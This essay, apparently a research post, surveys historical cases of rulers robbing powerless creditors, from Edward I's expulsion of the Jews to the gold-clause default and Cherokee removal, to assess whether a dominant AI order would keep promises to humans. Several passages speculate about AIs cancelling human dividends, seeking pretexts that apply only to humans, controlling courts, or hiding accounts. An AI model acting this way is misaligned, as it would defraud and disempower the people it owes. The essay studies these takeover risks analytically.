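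Barzel (1992), in *Confiscation by the Ruler*, argues that the king protected these lenders because he could tax them. Suppose they have 1,000 to lend, and the king could earn 100 a year by seizing the money and using it himself. If he can collect 150 a year by taxing their profits, he does better to let them keep the money and help them collect their loans. If new competitors drive down interest rates and he can collect only 80, he does better to seize everything. Barzel thinks this is roughly what happened as Italian bankers, who seem to have paid no such tax, spread through England after 1223.

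English kings protected Jewish lenders for a time. In 1190 attackers at York massacred the city's Jews, apparently to burn the records of what people owed them. The crown then made lenders register every loan and kept the records in locked chests. This made debts easier to collect, but it also let the king find out exactly what each lender owned. In the 1230s Henry III usually demanded about £3,000 at a time from the whole community. He demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244, and sent people who couldn't pay to the Tower of London. He also forbade Jews to leave England, so they couldn't escape to a less greedy ruler, which is what protects people in one of Thompson's settings. The demands ruined the richest lenders, and by the 1270s the community could pay little tax. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews and took their houses and unpaid loans.

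Koyama doubts that Italian credit explains the expulsion. The Italians lent to a tiny elite, so they did not take over the Jews' ordinary customers. Henry made his huge demands after Parliament had stopped granting him new taxes in 1237, so he seems to have been short of other money. Edward's other source of money in 1290 was taxation. In return for the expulsion, Parliament granted him a tax of £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received. He never collected most of the £20,000 or so in unpaid loans that he seized.

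Many landowners had lost estates when courtiers bought up Jewish loans cheaply and collected them ruthlessly. Edward had agreed in 1275 to end Jewish moneylending, but Parliament did not trust him to keep his word while any Jews remained in England. Expelling the Jews ruined them, but it made his promise believable to Parliament, which could refuse him money. The Jews had no such power. Koyama does not discuss AI, but a dominant AI order might do something similar. If powerful AIs opposed paying dividends to humans, the order might cancel the dividends to win those AIs' support, even if doing so saved it very little.

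Four years after the expulsion, Edward turned on his own bankers, the Ricciardi of Lucca. They collected his customs duties and advanced him money, and he usually owed them between £10,000 and £20,000. Their leverage over him was his need for further loans. When war with France broke out in 1294, cash was scarce across Europe and they could not lend. Edward seized their wool and the debts that other people owed them, recovering about £50,000, according to VoxEU's *The Ricciardi and Edward I*. He had no better source of credit waiting, so Veitch's claim about timing doesn't fit this case well. The idea of a self-enforcing agreement explains it better, because the bankers lost their protection when they could no longer lend.

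Edward had borrowed at about 15 percent a year before his default, but some lenders charged him 40 or even 150 percent afterwards. He also raised as much as £280,000 in taxes, seven times his ordinary yearly income, which contributed to a constitutional crisis in 1297. Bell, Brooks and Moore present all this as a consequence of the default. But the Ricciardi had no cash to give him, so he would have needed much of that tax money anyway. The clearest cost of the default involved his new bankers, the Frescobaldi of Florence. Their depositors feared that he would ruin the Frescobaldi too and rushed to withdraw their money, and Edward promised the bank £10,000 in compensation, a fifth of what he had recovered from the Ricciardi.

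The Templars had far more power than either group. They were an order of fighting monks who answered to the pope, owned estates in many countries and had become major lenders in France. Philip IV of France, who was heavily in debt, arrested the French Templars in 1307. Barzel notes that Italians had by then gained a major role in French finance, as Veitch's claim would predict.

Philip also accused the Templars of heresy. Other rulers had shown little interest in copying the emperor Frederick II when he earlier seized Templar estates in Sicily, but they could not so easily ignore a charge of heresy. In 1312 the pope dissolved the order and gave most of its property to a rival order, the Hospitallers, so Philip could not keep it all. The charge also gave Philip's other creditors a reason to feel safe, as long as nobody could call them heretics. AIs could look for a similar pretext that applied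 only to humans.

Philip had already moved against France's Jews on the morning of July 22, 1306, when soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in the country (Johnson and Koyama, 2019, *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking*). The crown readmitted Jews in 1317 and expelled them again in 1394. A ruler who robs people with few other places to live has less to fear from losing their trust, because they may have to deal with him again anyway.

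Italian lenders were not always a safe replacement. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin, 2015) finds that from the mid-thirteenth century, kings, bishops and local rulers across western Europe also repeatedly expelled foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy.

A new source of money was therefore probably only one reason for these seizures. A king gains by robbing a lender when the lender's wealth is worth more to him than the lender's future services. Those services lose value if a competitor appears, the lender runs out of money, or a war makes the king care mainly about this year. North and Weingast emphasise war, which can make even a settled king as short-sighted as Olson's roving bandit. A handful of seizures cannot show which cause mattered most, and Barzel calls the English evidence "rather spotty".

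### A promise to pay in gold

American bondholders in 1933 were much better placed than medieval moneylenders, because they could vote and sue. Many bonds, public and private, had a gold clause promising payment in gold or its equivalent. Congress cancelled these clauses in June 1933, and the following January President Franklin Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. A $1,000 bond had promised about 48 ounces, now worth $1,693, but its holder received only $1,000. This 41 percent loss is close to the average loss creditors take when states restructure their debts. In *American Default* (2018), one of the books Gill reviews, Sebastian Edwards treats this as a default on both domestic and foreign creditors.

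The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that Congress had no right to cancel the promise on the government's own bonds. But by five votes to four it awarded bondholders nothing extra, reasoning that prices had fallen and they had not shown any loss of buying power. Roosevelt had drafted a speech in case the government lost, arguing that it must "look beyond the narrow letter of contractual obligations", so bondholders might have collected nothing even if they had won. Congress later barred most further claims from the courts.

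The United States went on borrowing cheaply after it refused to honor the gold clauses in its bonds in 1933. It had a good excuse in the Depression, since enforcing every gold clause would have raised the debts of many struggling private borrowers by 69 percent. Lenders who thought the default excusable had little reason to expect another. Bondholders also received the full dollar amount printed on their bonds, and few other governments looked safer.

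This case is weak evidence about powerless creditors, but it shows how little a court can do against a debtor prepared to defy it. If AI systems took over the courts, humans might win a case and still not get paid. Still, Roosevelt's government defended its decision before the judges, which it need not have done if it cared nothing for the law.

### Treaties, land and trust money

The United States made hundreds of treaties and other agreements with Native American nations. The nations typically gave up land in return for peace, regular payments and a guarantee of the land they kept. At first they had leverage because they could fight or ally themselves with Britain or Spain. The political scientist Arthur Spirling compared the wording of nearly 600 of these documents and reported in 2012 that the terms became harsher as the United States grew stronger. Congress ended formal treaty-making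 with tribes in 1871, but Spirling found that this made little difference to the terms, so the balance of power seems to have mattered more than the legal form.

Spirling's study concerns what the tribes could get in new agreements, but the United States also broke promises it had made when the tribes were stronger. Treaties guaranteed the Cherokees their land in Georgia, and in 1832 the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed away the land for $5 million against the wishes of the tribe's government. Soldiers forced most of the remaining Cherokees west in 1838, and thousands died.

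Assadi blames the removal of the Cherokee on racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers off their land. Even if the removal made other tribes distrustful and later wars worse, as Assadi argues, that risk did not prevent it. The settlers who got the land did not have to pay for those wars. British investors bought large amounts of American state bonds in the same decade, so the distrust did not spread to everyone who dealt with Americans. The removal supports Assadi's view that robbing a weaker group can harm the stronger one, but it is evidence against the hope that the prospect of such harm will protect the weaker group.

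In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the Europeans who drove tribes off their land were, from their own point of view, in the last round of a game. They may have felt nothing about betraying foreigners who could no longer threaten them, and their countries had no spotless reputation to lose.

Assadi accepts that British colonists in Tasmania probably did gain by taking everything. After 1800, they killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in a short war and sent the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi overstates the case in saying that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. In 1846, survivors on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had freely given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. They had no way to make Britain keep its side, and the colony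 kept the land.

Tasmania fits Assadi's warning about sudden contact, but the Cherokees had lived beside American settlers and traded with them for decades. Through this gradual contact they gained laws and allies and brought a case to the Supreme Court, but they still lost their land. Their experience gives reason to doubt that humans will be safe if AIs enter the economy slowly.

A less visible loss began in 1887, when Congress started dividing reservations into individual plots. The government held many of these plots in trust, leased them to ranchers, loggers and oil companies, and was supposed to pass the income on to the owners. Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet tribe, sued in 1996 because the government couldn't account for the money. The owners once sought $47 billion. A judge awarded them $455.6 million in 2008, an appeals court threw out the award, and the government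 settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. More than half of the settlement was for buying small shares in the land.

The owners had nothing to withhold from the government, and they collected something only because American courts could still embarrass and obstruct American officials. Even then, nobody could establish how much they were owed, because the government was responsible for the records and had kept them badly. Human shareholders would have the same difficulty if an AI order kept the only accounts, and they might be underpaid for decades without being able to prove it.

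### Payments that nobody could have forced

The United States still sends cloth every year to the Haudenosaunee, also called the Iroquois, under a 1794 treaty. The treaty promised them $4,500 a year in goods at a time when the United States badly wanted to keep them out of a war. They could do very little today if the cloth stopped. Until 2020 the government also paid a pension of $73.13 a month to Irene Triplett, whose father had fought in the Civil War.

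These payments probably survived partly because they were cheap. The treaty goods were a real expense in 1794, but $4,500 is a trivial sum for the American government now. Stopping the cloth would take some effort and make whoever did it look mean.

By the same reasoning, an AI order might find it easier to keep paying a fixed sum than a fixed share. Suppose it produces 100 a year, owes humans 5 a year, and grows by 20 percent annually. After twenty years, a fixed payment of 5 would be 0.13 percent of its output, while a 5 percent share would be about 192 a year. Humans with the fixed claim would be safer but have a far smaller part of the economy. Even they might not be entirely safe, since Edward expelled the English Jews when they had little left to take.

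India's princes had a more valuable claim, which lasted about two decades. Assadi notes that Britain let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948. The princes were useful to the British, who ruled much of India through them. When independent India absorbed their states, it promised them yearly payments in its constitution. The government tried to stop paying in 1970, but the Supreme Court blocked it. Indira Gandhi then won an election by a large margin, and in 1971 her government amended the constitution to end the payments.

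India's princes gave up power in return for a guaranteed income, and their position resembles what many human shareholders hope for. India kept paying them long after they had lost their armies. But the guarantee depended on a constitution that other people could change, and those people came to see the payments as an unfair privilege.

England's Stuart kings repaid even some loans they had obtained by threats. In 1604–05 the crown forced its subjects to lend it £111,891, nominally for a year. By December 1609 it had repaid all but £20,363, according to North and Weingast. The lenders could not refuse the king, but they had some power over him, because wealthy subjects had a voice in Parliament and he needed Parliament to vote him taxes.

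### How far these cases can be trusted

Chroniclers wrote about seizures because seizures were dramatic, but they had little reason to mention a king who paid on time. Suppose rulers owed money to 200 powerless creditors, paid 180 of them and robbed 20. If chroniclers recorded half of the robberies but only one in ninety of the payments, they would describe ten robberies and two payments. A reader would conclude that rulers robbed 83 percent of powerless creditors, when the true figure was 10 percent.

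Historians may have exaggerated the default of Edward III of England, which many blame for the collapse of two great Florentine banks, the Bardi and the Peruzzi, in the 1340s. Hunt argues in *A New Look at the Dealings of the Bardi and Peruzzi* that the banks never had enough money to lend him the sums usually quoted, and that they may have recovered part of what they did lend.

There is also an opposite bias, since historians may never hear of some of the worst cases. A community that its ruler destroys may leave few records and no heirs to complain. The cases here cannot show how often powerful debtors cheat, but they can help show what changed shortly before a debtor stopped paying.

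These cases also involve only humans. Religious hatred and racism made several of the seizures easier, and AIs might have no equivalent. But habit, shame and loyalty to old soldiers probably kept some of the payments going, and AIs might lack those too. Every debtor also needed somebody's cooperation. Edward needed Parliament, Philip needed the pope, and Roosevelt needed voters. Dominant AIs might need other AIs in the same way, but a single AI that ran everything would need nobody, which has never been true of a human ruler.
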